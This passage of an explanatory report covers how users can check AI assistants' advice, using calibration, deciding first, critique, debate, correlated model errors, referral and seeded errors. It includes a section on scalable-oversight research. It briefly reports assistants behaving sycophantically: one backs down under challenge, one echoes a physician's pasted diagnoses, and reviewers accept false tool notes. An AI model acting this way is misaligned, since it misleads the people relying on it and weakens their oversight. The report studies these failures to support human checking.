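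The verbal logic questions in Cohen and colleagues' study show the same weakness, because the model often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers. The probabilities were more useful in the visual puzzles. Cohen and colleagues tested a rule that used the AI's answer when its top choice was much more probable than the next one, and the person's answer otherwise. This rule would have been 69.5% accurate, compared with 60.5% for people using the probabilities themselves. The researchers calculated this from existing answers, so the rule still needs a test on new ones.

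Before showing probabilities to users, an organisation should check them against a sample of answers marked right or wrong. If a quarter of the answers labelled "90% certain" turn out to be wrong, it would be clearer to replace the percentage with an instruction, such as "look this up before acting".

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A user who writes down an answer before reading the assistant's has something independent to compare it with. If the answer is a list, the comparison may also reveal items the assistant left out.

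In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways to make people think before they accept advice. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, three quarters of which were right. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

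People who saw the suggestion immediately followed 64% of the wrong ones, compared with 48% in the groups that first had to decide, wait or click. Overall accuracy barely differed (56% and 57%), which implies that those groups did slightly worse when the AI was right, following about 67% of right suggestions instead of 72%. By these figures, they were better at telling good suggestions from bad (a d′ of about 0.5, compared with 0.2), but most suggestions were right, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Adding such a step makes sense where missing an error does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

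When the AI was wrong, people in these groups still did worse than people with no AI, choosing the right ingredient 27% of the time compared with 49%. The 48% and 27% figures combine all three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show how much deciding first helps by itself.

A more recent trial with doctors found no overall advantage in deciding before seeing the AI's analysis. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports how 70 American physicians handled written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians who decided first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who decided first scored about nine points lower, a statistically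 significant difference.

The trial doesn't show which order catches more errors, because the researchers planted none. The AI working alone scored higher on average than the physicians did without it. When advice is that good, anything that makes people follow it more closely will probably raise their scores. The other order might do better in a trial with planted errors.

Deciding first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, though that difference could also be chance. When Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds. For a clinician who sees 30 patients a day, that would add about 30 to 45 minutes.

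Required checks can also be unpopular. Participants in the carbohydrate experiment found the systems that made them decide, wait or click more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people generally preferred to avoid mental effort. The physicians didn't seem to mind deciding first, since 98% of those who did so enjoyed working with the tool, but they had volunteered for a one-hour session. Requiring it for every patient for years may be less popular, and users under pressure could start typing random first answers to get past the screen.

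Users should not show the assistant their first answer before it gives its own, because its agreement is then very weak evidence that the answer is right. In the physicians' trial, those who decided first then pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently, but in a sample of 29 of these cases, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matching cases where the AI went first.

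A one-line note on paper avoids this problem and takes only seconds. It is best to require one only when the decision is serious and the user knows enough to form a view.

### Asking the same assistant again

When users doubt an answer, the easiest thing to do is ask again. *How Do You Explain ChatGPT to a Community Health Worker?* (Vota, 2025) describes interviews in which 12 community health workers in rural India said they would respond to a wrong diagnosis by checking "through the app twice and thrice", as one put it, until it gave the answer they expected. Vota presents the findings as if they concerned generative AI, but the original interviews, with 21 workers in 2020, were about an imaginary app that diagnosed pneumonia through a phone's camera. They show what the workers thought they would do, but the habit would be just as risky with a chatbot.

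A thermometer can give a bad reading, and one worker pointed out that a baby's photo might be unclear. A sharper photo gives the app better information, but asking the same question again with the same information mostly repeats whatever caused the error.

Suppose that an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and repeats 90% of its wrong answers when asked again, along with all its right ones. A matching second answer then lowers the chance of error only from 10% to about 9%:

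0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90) = 0.09

If the second opinion came from an independent source that shared only 5% of the assistant's errors and was otherwise right, agreement would lower the chance that the answer is wrong to about 0.6%. Asking a different AI system may come closer to this than asking the same one again, though two systems can share errors.

Repeating the question until the expected answer appears is worse, because the user then takes a chance match as confirmation. The same patient details can produce different answers, as happened between participants in the physicians' trial. If the assistant gives the user's own wrong diagnosis 20% of the time, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of doing so at least once in five attempts.

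Asking again can also raise confidence without improving the answer. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then revisited them with follow-up requests such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". They kept their answer in 44 of 47 cases and corrected it in three. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Many of the first answers were already right, which left little to correct. Some of the added confidence was also justified, because participants could ask for sources and read them. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times despite a wrong one from ChatGPT, and seven of those cases involved checking sources.

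Asking the assistant again can do harm if it reassures the technician enough to skip the meter check, which is worth $48 in the motor example. Asking again may still look worthwhile under the cost rule, because if it revealed 5% of errors, it would prevent $3 of waste for a few cents.

If a second answer differs from the first, at least one of them is wrong, so the user should turn to another check. The user should still treat the answer as unchecked when the two agree. The user should also do so when the assistant backs down after a challenge, since language models often change their answers under pressure. In the physicians' trial, the AI said that a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C) had a fever. When a physician objected, the AI agreed that this was technically not a fever, but the physician had already caught the error by comparing the answer with the case notes.

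### A short checking procedure

The proposed procedure below puts the cost rule in a form users can remember. An organisation should test it with seeded errors before relying on it.

1. Find the statement in the answer that would do the most damage if it were wrong.
2. Use the table to decide how much checking it needs.
3. Before checking, decide what result would prove the statement wrong.
4. If the check contradicts the assistant, don't split the difference or ask it again. Follow the protocol, or call someone.

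| If the advice is wrong, the damage is | Example | Before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and easy to undo | Cleaning a filter | No check needed; see whether it works |
| Minor but permanent | Drilling a new hole in a panel | One quick measurement or lookup |
| Serious but reversible if someone notices in time | Raising a pump's pressure setting | One independent check; set a time to look again and a sign that means stop |
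| Serious and permanent | Giving an injection, or spraying a whole field | Write down your own answer before reading the assistant's; make an independent check; call someone if the check is weak or the answers differ |

If a case fits a known failure pattern, the user should move down one row in the table. If the required check is impossible, the user should look for a reversible step, such as spraying one row of plants and waiting two days, or leaving a machine switched off until someone can inspect it. But waiting can also do serious harm. A health worker with a convulsing child should start the protocol's emergency steps immediately and check the assistant's other suggestions afterwards.

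## Supporting users who cannot judge the answer themselves

An independent check is useful only if the user can interpret its result. A community health worker may have no instrument or protocol relevant to the question, and may know far less medicine than the assistant. AI researchers face the same difficulty when they rate answers they couldn't have written. *Scalable oversight* is their name for methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided. These methods are still mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

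### Sandwiching experiments

Researchers usually test such methods with a *sandwiching* experiment, so called because the model knows more than the people supervising it but less than a group of experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes how non-experts use some aid to get good work out of the model, and experts who have stayed out of it until then judge the result. The aid succeeds to the extent that the non-experts do as well as experts would have in their place. A repair depot could run the same test by having trainees make repairs with an assistant's help and then having a senior engineer mark their work.

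In an early experiment of this kind, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with a language model answered exam questions and questions about long texts better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people who sent the model more than one message did worse on the exam questions. The improvement on those questions may have come simply from people answering what they knew and accepting the model's answers for the rest, which works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

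Recchia and colleagues then ran a harder test. Each of 192 online participants answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered first alone and then again after questioning GPT-3.5. The researchers chose questions so that the model's own answer was right three times in four. Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after the conversation, so they would have done slightly better by copying the model every time.

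In a second study, people had more time and could use the internet. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer, again right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Ten people who had only web search also scored 73%. After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, perhaps because they took support for any part of it as support for the conclusion.

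### Criticism from a second model

In *critique*, a second model reads the case and the assistant's answer and lists possible flaws. The user decides which of them are real, then keeps or changes the answer. Suppose the assistant gives a torque for the bolts on a pump, and one listed flaw is that the figure is for steel while this housing looks like aluminium. The technician may never have thought about the metal, but can check it with a magnet.

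Judging a criticism may take less knowledge than finding the flaw. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 Chinese graduates and several sets of exam questions. In mathematics, participants who answered the questions themselves got 66% right. Those who compared two other people's solutions before answering got 83%, and those who also read two written comparisons of those solutions got 91%.

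Much of that gain comes from having several people work on the same question. A majority vote using about the same total effort reached 87% in mathematics. Across the five subjects, people who judged criticisms beat the vote among critics by an average of 1.6 percentage points, and in Chinese reading they didn't beat it.

The same people then attempted harder questions, with answers and criticisms from an AI. The table shows three of the four combinations of subject and model.

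| Questions and model | Person alone | AI alone | Person with two AI answers | Person with two AI criticisms as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% |

People did better than the AI when they could see its work, unlike the participants in the law and medicine study. But most of the improvement came from reading two answers. From the percentages, each figure seems to be based on 64 judgements. If so, the criticisms added two, one and five right answers in the three cases, and chance could explain gains that small. A further layer of criticism lowered accuracy in all three. Each question also took between 16 and 25 minutes, longer than a consultation in the Kenyan clinics.

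A critic also raises false alarms. In *ACT as Human* (2025), AI critics checking the labels on pictures and other data wrongly flagged about 5–15% of all items. If a critic wrongly flagged 100 of an assistant's 1,000 answers and correctly flagged 70 of its 100 errors, 59% of the alarms would be false, so a user who trusted every alarm would reject more right answers than wrong ones. Tuning a critic to find more flaws also tends to make it invent more. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) mentions this trade-off in connection with CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built for computer code.

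Among AI models, judging a criticism sometimes seems to take less knowledge than answering the question. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), the old model GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly but agreed with a much stronger model on 95.3% of its verdicts about criticisms. Agreement can overstate a judge's skill, though, because if nearly all the criticisms were bad, a judge who rejected every one would score just as well. Recchia and colleagues also cite work by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to show what was wrong with a subtly faulty program, even when they could write a correct one.

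The best field evidence, from the Nigerian trial, is discouraging. The assistant acted as a critic, commenting on plans that health workers had drafted, and the workers followed its right suggestions hardly more often than its wrong ones. A criticism reduces what the user needs to know when it points to something the user can see or look up, as in the magnet example. But a health worker without a reference book can't check a criticism like "The gap should be four hours, not two", and now has two unsupported numbers instead of one.

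The critic could therefore show users its evidence without its verdict. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by asking online participants whether sentences written by the AI model Gemini were factually accurate. They used 280 sentences on which a fact-checking AI had low confidence. People without help judged 69.3% correctly, while those who saw only the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations judged 73.3% correctly. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, and did no harm on those it had got wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

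People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 84–86%, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. This is a reason to have a critic quote the manual and leave the conclusion to the technician. The technician still has to understand the quotation and decide whether it applies. The participants were also checking general facts, not a patient or a machine.

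### Debate between two models

In *debate*, two models argue for different answers, usually over several rounds, and a less knowledgeable person decides which answer is right. Each debater is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to follow the argument.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants in total. The questions were about little-known technology, such as whether American policy in the 1970s had limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only exploratory research. In the main experiment, participants chose between two statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single model that argued for one statement, whether true or false,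 and that group's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement is statistically significant, but the final score is low. Participants started below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the topic. Judging from the percentages, there were about 92 participants, so the 95% margin of error on the final score is about ±10 points, a range that still includes 50%.

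The comparison also overstates the benefit of debate, because the single model had to defend the false statement half of the time, whereas an assistant at work argues for the answer it considers right, and usually is right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test, as of 2025, in which human judges using such a method had beaten the advice of a modern model that could choose which side to argue. In their first study, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. This helped when the model's preferred answer was wrong, but overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73% against 69%).

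Debate can also make people doubt good advice. Jain and colleagues tested a one-round debate as one of their aids, and it did not mislead people when the AI was wrong. But it also did not help them when the AI was right. People without help misjudged 29% of the sentences the AI got right, and people who saw the debate did no better. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict misjudged only 14–16%.

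A judge still has to know quite a lot. In these experiments, one of the two answers was always right, so the judge could find it by spotting the weaker case. On a farm, both models may be wrong about the leaf. And when debaters assert conflicting facts, the judge can't tell which is true through sound reasoning alone. Carro and colleagues note that earlier debates worked better when the debaters had a source text that the judge could not see, probably because they could bring in information the judge lacked. Models debating a repair would then need to quote the manufacturer's manual, and the technician would need to recognise which pump the passage describes.

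Several users working together can each read the debate and vote. Carro and colleagues found that group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when groups weighted each vote by the person's confidence. Discussion after the debate did not improve individual accuracy, so users should write down their votes before they confer.

### When two models make the same mistake

Both aids depend on the second model catching the first one's errors. If an assistant and a critic are each wrong in 10% of cases, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If the critic shares half of the assistant's errors, both are wrong in 5%.

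Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. With error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors,

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In this example, sharing half the errors means a correlation of 0.44. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge whether statements were true. With one method of reading the models' internal states, errors correlated at 0.36 on average between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. The models' written verdicts had a similar correlation of about 0.25.

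If each model errs in 10% of cases, the formula and these figures imply that both are wrong in 4.2% of cases when they come from the same family and 3.3% when they come from different families. Buying the critic from another company therefore lowers the rate by only 0.9 percentage points. A critic from the same family that errs in 5% of cases would lower it to about 2.9%, so the critic's accuracy matters at least as much as using a different family.

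Users who cannot judge an answer themselves can't rely on agreement among several models, because models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items.

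In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. Some shared failures may be due to faulty questions or shared misconceptions, two possibilities raised in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026). Newer models will make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

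Asking the opposite question can expose some errors that two models share. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. On three of the test sets, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, both models contradicted themselves in this way on 30–78% of the shared errors in their written verdicts. A health worker could ask in separate conversations whether two medicines are safe together and whether they are dangerous together. If both answers are yes, the worker has a reason to call someone. Consistent answers prove little, because a model can be wrong both times.

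An AI reviewer can also inherit an error from a tool. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked AI models to look for security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, which lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the reported problem and disputed the note. Telling the models to be wary didn't reliably help. Having one model verify each note separately before it reviewed the code recovered 12 points. A second model gained only half as much, which could be chance.

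*Who Does What?* reports weak evidence, from a tiny sample, that a model giving a second opinion in medicine was more likely to defer to a doctor who reported a finding as absent than to one who reported it as present. If the pattern holds for field assistants, a note such as "sensor calibrated" or "no danger signs" needs checking more than a warning does, because a model reviewing the notes will probably accept it.

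### Which cases to refer to an expert

An obvious rule is to refer cases to people when the AI is unsure. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking AI 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. The AI was right on 87.7% of all the sentences. On the 280 with the lowest confidence, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people without help was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those 280 to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when people saw the quotations.

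But the rule misses errors the AI makes with confidence. By these figures the AI made about 236 errors, and only 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that reached a person. The other 125, more than half, went unchecked. An organisation should therefore also refer cases for reasons unrelated to the AI's confidence, such as a known failure pattern or an irreversible decision.

Disagreement is another such reason. Berger and colleagues describe a scheme in which a person and an AI answer separately, and a second person decides if they differ. Suppose that a field user is right about 70% of yes-or-no decisions, an assistant about 80% and an expert about 95%, and that their errors are independent. The user and the assistant agree on the right answer in 56% of cases and disagree in 38%:

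0.70 × 0.80 + 0.38 × 0.95 = 0.92

Together, the user, the assistant and the expert are right 92% of the time. The expert never sees the 6% of cases in which the user and the assistant are both wrong. That share would rise to 11.5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.3 rather than zero, which is plausible when the assistant knows only what the user typed.

Referrals take up the expert's time. If ten health workers each make 20 such decisions a day, 38% comes to 76 referrals. At ten minutes each, they would take one doctor nearly 13 hours. A doctor with only two hours could not handle 64 of them, and each call taken would use time that could have helped another patient. The organisation should therefore rank cases in advance by how much harm a call is likely to prevent per minute, putting possible danger signs first and excluding disagreements over which of two harmless creams to use.

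The expert, like any colleague, should hear the AI's answer last. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people took over cases where an AI had low confidence and saw its two leading answers. They adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. The participants weren't specialists, but the radiologists and dermatologists in earlier sections were also swayed by wrong AI suggestions.

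Little of this evidence comes from fieldwork. The critique and debate experiments tested people on exam questions and factual statements, with no patient or machine in front of them. Referral has been studied in conditions closer to ordinary work, as when supervisors stepped in for ASHABot. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where software could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught its errors. An organisation that sets up a referral rule should test it by planting some confidently worded errors in the assistant's answers and counting how many reach the expert.

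### Without a connection

A user who expects to be out of range needs the referral rule on paper, with a safe action for each decision that normally requires a call. For a health worker, that might be giving the first dose in the national protocol and arranging transport to a named clinic.

A small model that runs on the phone can critique the assistant's answer, but it shouldn't decide whether the answer is right. When Carro and colleagues had the small open model Gemma-3-4B judge debates, its accuracy fell from 72.3% before it read them to 47.5% afterwards. It is safer to use such a model to suggest things to check, such as the metal of the housing, and to ignore its approval of an answer.

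A brief text message may get through where a call won't. It should give the findings, the decision the user faces and the deadline for acting, and leave out the assistant's answer. The user can then take the safe step and wait. If the same question keeps coming in from places with no signal, the expert should write the answer into the printed guide.

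## Keeping detection up once errors are rare

Training, checks and outside help all depend on users doubting some of the assistant's answers, and users have less reason to doubt a better assistant. Suppose a nurse sees 1,000 recommendations over 50 working days, and 20 of them are wrong. The nurse rejects 70% of the wrong ones (14) and 10% of the right ones (98). Only one in eight of these 112 rejections is justified.

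This nurse judges advice well, with a d′ of about 1.8, but the experience is discouraging. The nurse needlessly doubts the assistant about twice a day and is right to doubt it only once every three or four days. If the assistant had made 200 errors instead of 20, a nurse with the same catch rate and false rejection rate would have rejected its advice 220 times, and 64% of those rejections would have been justified.

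The nurse will probably learn to doubt the assistant less. If the nurse starts rejecting only 2% of correct recommendations and d′ (the ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones) stays the same, the nurse will catch 40% of errors instead of 70%.

Doubting less can still be reasonable. The nurse's 112 rejections included 14 errors and 98 right answers, so they were better than following everything only if missing an error does more than seven times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. An organisation can reduce the harm of needless doubts by making advice quick to check. If the nurse resolves each needless doubt with a two-minute lookup and then follows the advice, all 98 take a little over three hours in 50 days.

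### Rare targets in visual search

The best evidence that people miss rare things comes from visual search, in which someone looks for a target such as a gun in an X-ray of a bag. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often targets appeared in a simulated baggage check. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

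Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer was present in about 1% of the images they read during that time. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. The setting also differed, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

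Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report larger shifts in the evidence required, a sign of possible publication bias, so the true average shift may be smaller.

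Feedback after every image made the shift larger, whereas in the training experiments, feedback on wrong advice made people warier. Feedback probably had these different effects because it teaches people how often errors occur. People learn to be careful in a practice session where half of the advice is wrong, but at work, where 2% is wrong, they learn that there is usually no need to doubt it.

How often each kind of target appears also affects detection. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A technician might therefore keep catching an assistant's common torque errors but miss a wiring error that comes up once a year.

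Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame drifting attention. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to hasty responses that people can correct if they get the chance. The second explanation is a reason to let users withdraw their acceptance of an assistant's advice at any point before they act on it.

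Most attempts to prevent these misses have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried several methods, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only brief periods of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

Adding reviewers can cause more errors to be missed. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling more people's judgements usually reduced misses, but not when individuals missed more than half of the targets. If three people each miss 60% of errors independently, a majority vote misses about 65%.

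### When the adviser is rarely wrong

Experiments with AI advisers point in a similar direction, although judging an assistant's advice differs from searching a picture because the user may have nothing to look for. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. In Carragher and Hancock's experiment, people relied more on an accurate AI than on a poor one, even when nobody had told them how accurate either was. In Fysh and Bindemann's, people who had received only correct advice, with feedback, later made more errors when the advice was wrong.

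Kokje and colleagues varied what they told people about the AI's accuracy. All 94 participants got advice from the same AI, which was right about 93% of the time, but they believed they were using several systems. When the AI was wrong, participants' odds of answering correctly were about 1.4 times as high if they had been told it was 70% accurate as if they had been told 95%. When it was right, their odds were 17% lower with the 70% figure, which had made them more sceptical of all its advice. The 1.4 estimate is rough, because each person saw only three or four wrong predictions at each stated accuracy.

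An assistant that misses a problem can also make the user less likely to find it. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British mammogram readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it. AI errors were deliberately common in that test.

These results don't show how users respond when an assistant errs once in 50 answers. Users may adjust less than the nurse in the example. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people's bids for a tool changed much less than its success rate did.

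### Total harm

A less watchful user with a better assistant may still do less harm than a watchful user with a worse one. The table extends the nurse's example to an assistant that gets 100 of 1,000 recommendations wrong. It assumes that d′ is always 1.8, that a missed error costs $500, and that rejecting a correct recommendation costs $20.

| | Errors missed | Right answers rejected | Total cost |
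|---|---|---|---|
| Better assistant, watchful user | 6 | 98 | $4,960 |
| Better assistant, relaxed user | 12 | 20 | $6,400 |
| Worse assistant, very watchful user | 17 | 180 | $12,100 |

The user would miss more errors with the better assistant than with the worse one only if they caught fewer than three of its 20 errors. But the errors that remain after an upgrade may each do more damage. If each of the 12 errors the relaxed user missed did just over 40% more harm than each error missed with the worse assistant, the total harm would be the same.

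*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* reached a similar conclusion by simulation. As the AI's accuracy rose from 50% to 90%, the simulated nurses relied on it slightly more, but their predicted error rate still fell. On moderately complex tasks, the rate for nurses with two years' experience fell from 33% to 8%. The simulation didn't cover accuracy above 90%, where errors become rare.

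An organisation should therefore usually take the better assistant and work to keep users watchful, rather than keep a worse one so that people stay alert.

### Loss of skill

A user who relies on an assistant for months may also get worse at working without it. The main evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres, which Sánchez describes in detail. The centres had introduced AI that marks possible adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

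Nobody assigned the centres or patients at random. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed between the two periods. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. The endoscopists may also have kept their skill but searched less carefully out of habit. Three months is too short to show whether the change lasts.

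Sánchez searched the literature up to August 2026 and found no other direct evidence of physicians losing diagnostic skill after using AI. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people who had worked with AI were more bored and less motivated when they went back to working alone, which hints at another mechanism.

Even if the loss is real, the AI may do more good than harm. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, similar software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If unaided detection fell by six points, the losses would outweigh the gains only if the software were unavailable for more than roughly 60–70% of procedures. This is a rough estimate because it combines figures from different hospitals. Endoscopists rarely have to work without the software, but a poor connection may often leave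 field users without an assistant.

An organisation can test how well its users work without the assistant, once before introducing it and again afterwards on new cases. The comparison needs about 800 cases in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a drop like the one in Poland, so small clinics or depots would have to pool their results. Regular work without the assistant is a sensible precaution for any task users must be able to do offline, although how much practice they need is unknown.

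### False threat images at airports

Many countries require airports to test baggage screeners with Threat Image Projection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Software adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray of a real traveller's bag. When the screener reports it, a message immediately says that the threat was fictitious. The system tracks each screener's results, and anyone whose monthly score is too low must take further training.

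Airports mainly use the system for training and monitoring, but the false threats may also help screeners stay alert. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that screeners were better at finding banned items when these were common, and that the improvement carried over to a later set where they were rare.

Becker and colleagues tested the idea with students searching for letters on a screen. In one experiment, adding extra targets raised the detection rate for ordinary targets from 68.0% to 75.6% without significantly increasing false alarms. But when all the extra targets were of one kind, people got no better at finding the other kind. An organisation that inserts only wrong doses should therefore not expect its users to get better at noticing missing tests.

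The extra trials also gave the students many more targets to find, raising the share of displays containing one from 10% to 25% in the first experiment. To raise an assistant's apparent error rate from 2% to 10%, an organisation would have to add about 89 seeded errors to every 1,000 recommendations, which would take a lot of time and could make users reject sound advice more often. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that inserting test cases was no better for detecting cancer than having two people read each image. It makes more sense to seed a few errors to measure the catch rate, and to treat any gain in alertness as a bonus.

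### Seeding errors in live fieldwork

The safest way to test health workers with planted errors is to invent the whole case, because a worker who misses a wrong dose in advice about a real child may give the child that dose. A baggage screener who misses a false gun harms nobody, because the gun was never in the bag. Evans and colleagues invented their cases by giving test mammograms fictitious names and identification numbers, and they kept the results out of official records. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report learned at once that the case was a test. All the radiologists had agreed to take part, and none reported recognising a test case during normal work.

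A farm advisory service that receives photographs could do the same with an old case whose outcome it knows. A nurse who sees patients in person would notice that an invented patient wasn't real, so the organisation would have to send a practice case at a quiet time. The nurse will know it is practice and may take more care than usual.

Planting an error in advice about a real case is much riskier, and an organisation should consider it only if the software can hold back the resulting order. As soon as the user accepts or rejects the advice, the screen should reveal the planted error and show the correct answer. The software should release the order only after the user has confirmed the correction. This has to work offline, in case the signal drops before the error is revealed.

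These safeguards are not enough when the user can act before touching the screen, which rules out planting errors during emergencies, injections and work on live wiring. Even after a correction, a wrong number can influence the user's next estimate, so it is best not to plant wrong numbers in any real case.

The organisation has to pool results across users to get a useful measurement. If 100 users each receive one seeded error every two weeks, four weeks of results will include about 200 errors, enough to estimate the overall catch rate to within about seven percentage points. A single user receives only 26 a year, which gives a margin of about ±19 points. A monthly pass mark like the airports' would be unfair because each user would see only about two seeded errors a month. If users had to catch at least one of the two, about 9% of those with a true catch rate of 70% would fail each month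 by chance.

### What to record

The software can automatically log the assistant's version, its advice, whether the user followed it and what the user did instead. Users need to add only their reason for rejecting advice, ideally with a single tap on "contradicts my measurement", "against protocol", "not possible here" or "not sure". Someone else should later record what happened to the patient, machine or crop.

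Longer forms probably discourage people from reporting errors. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 Americans to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the correct one. The second group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. The Nigerian health workers, who had to describe any error in writing, also reported very few.

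Sánchez cites a recommendation by Sokol, a medical ethicist, that doctors record why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice. This is a reason to ask users for more detail. One way to get it while keeping recording quick is to let the user tap a reason and move on, then have a supervisor phone about the serious cases.

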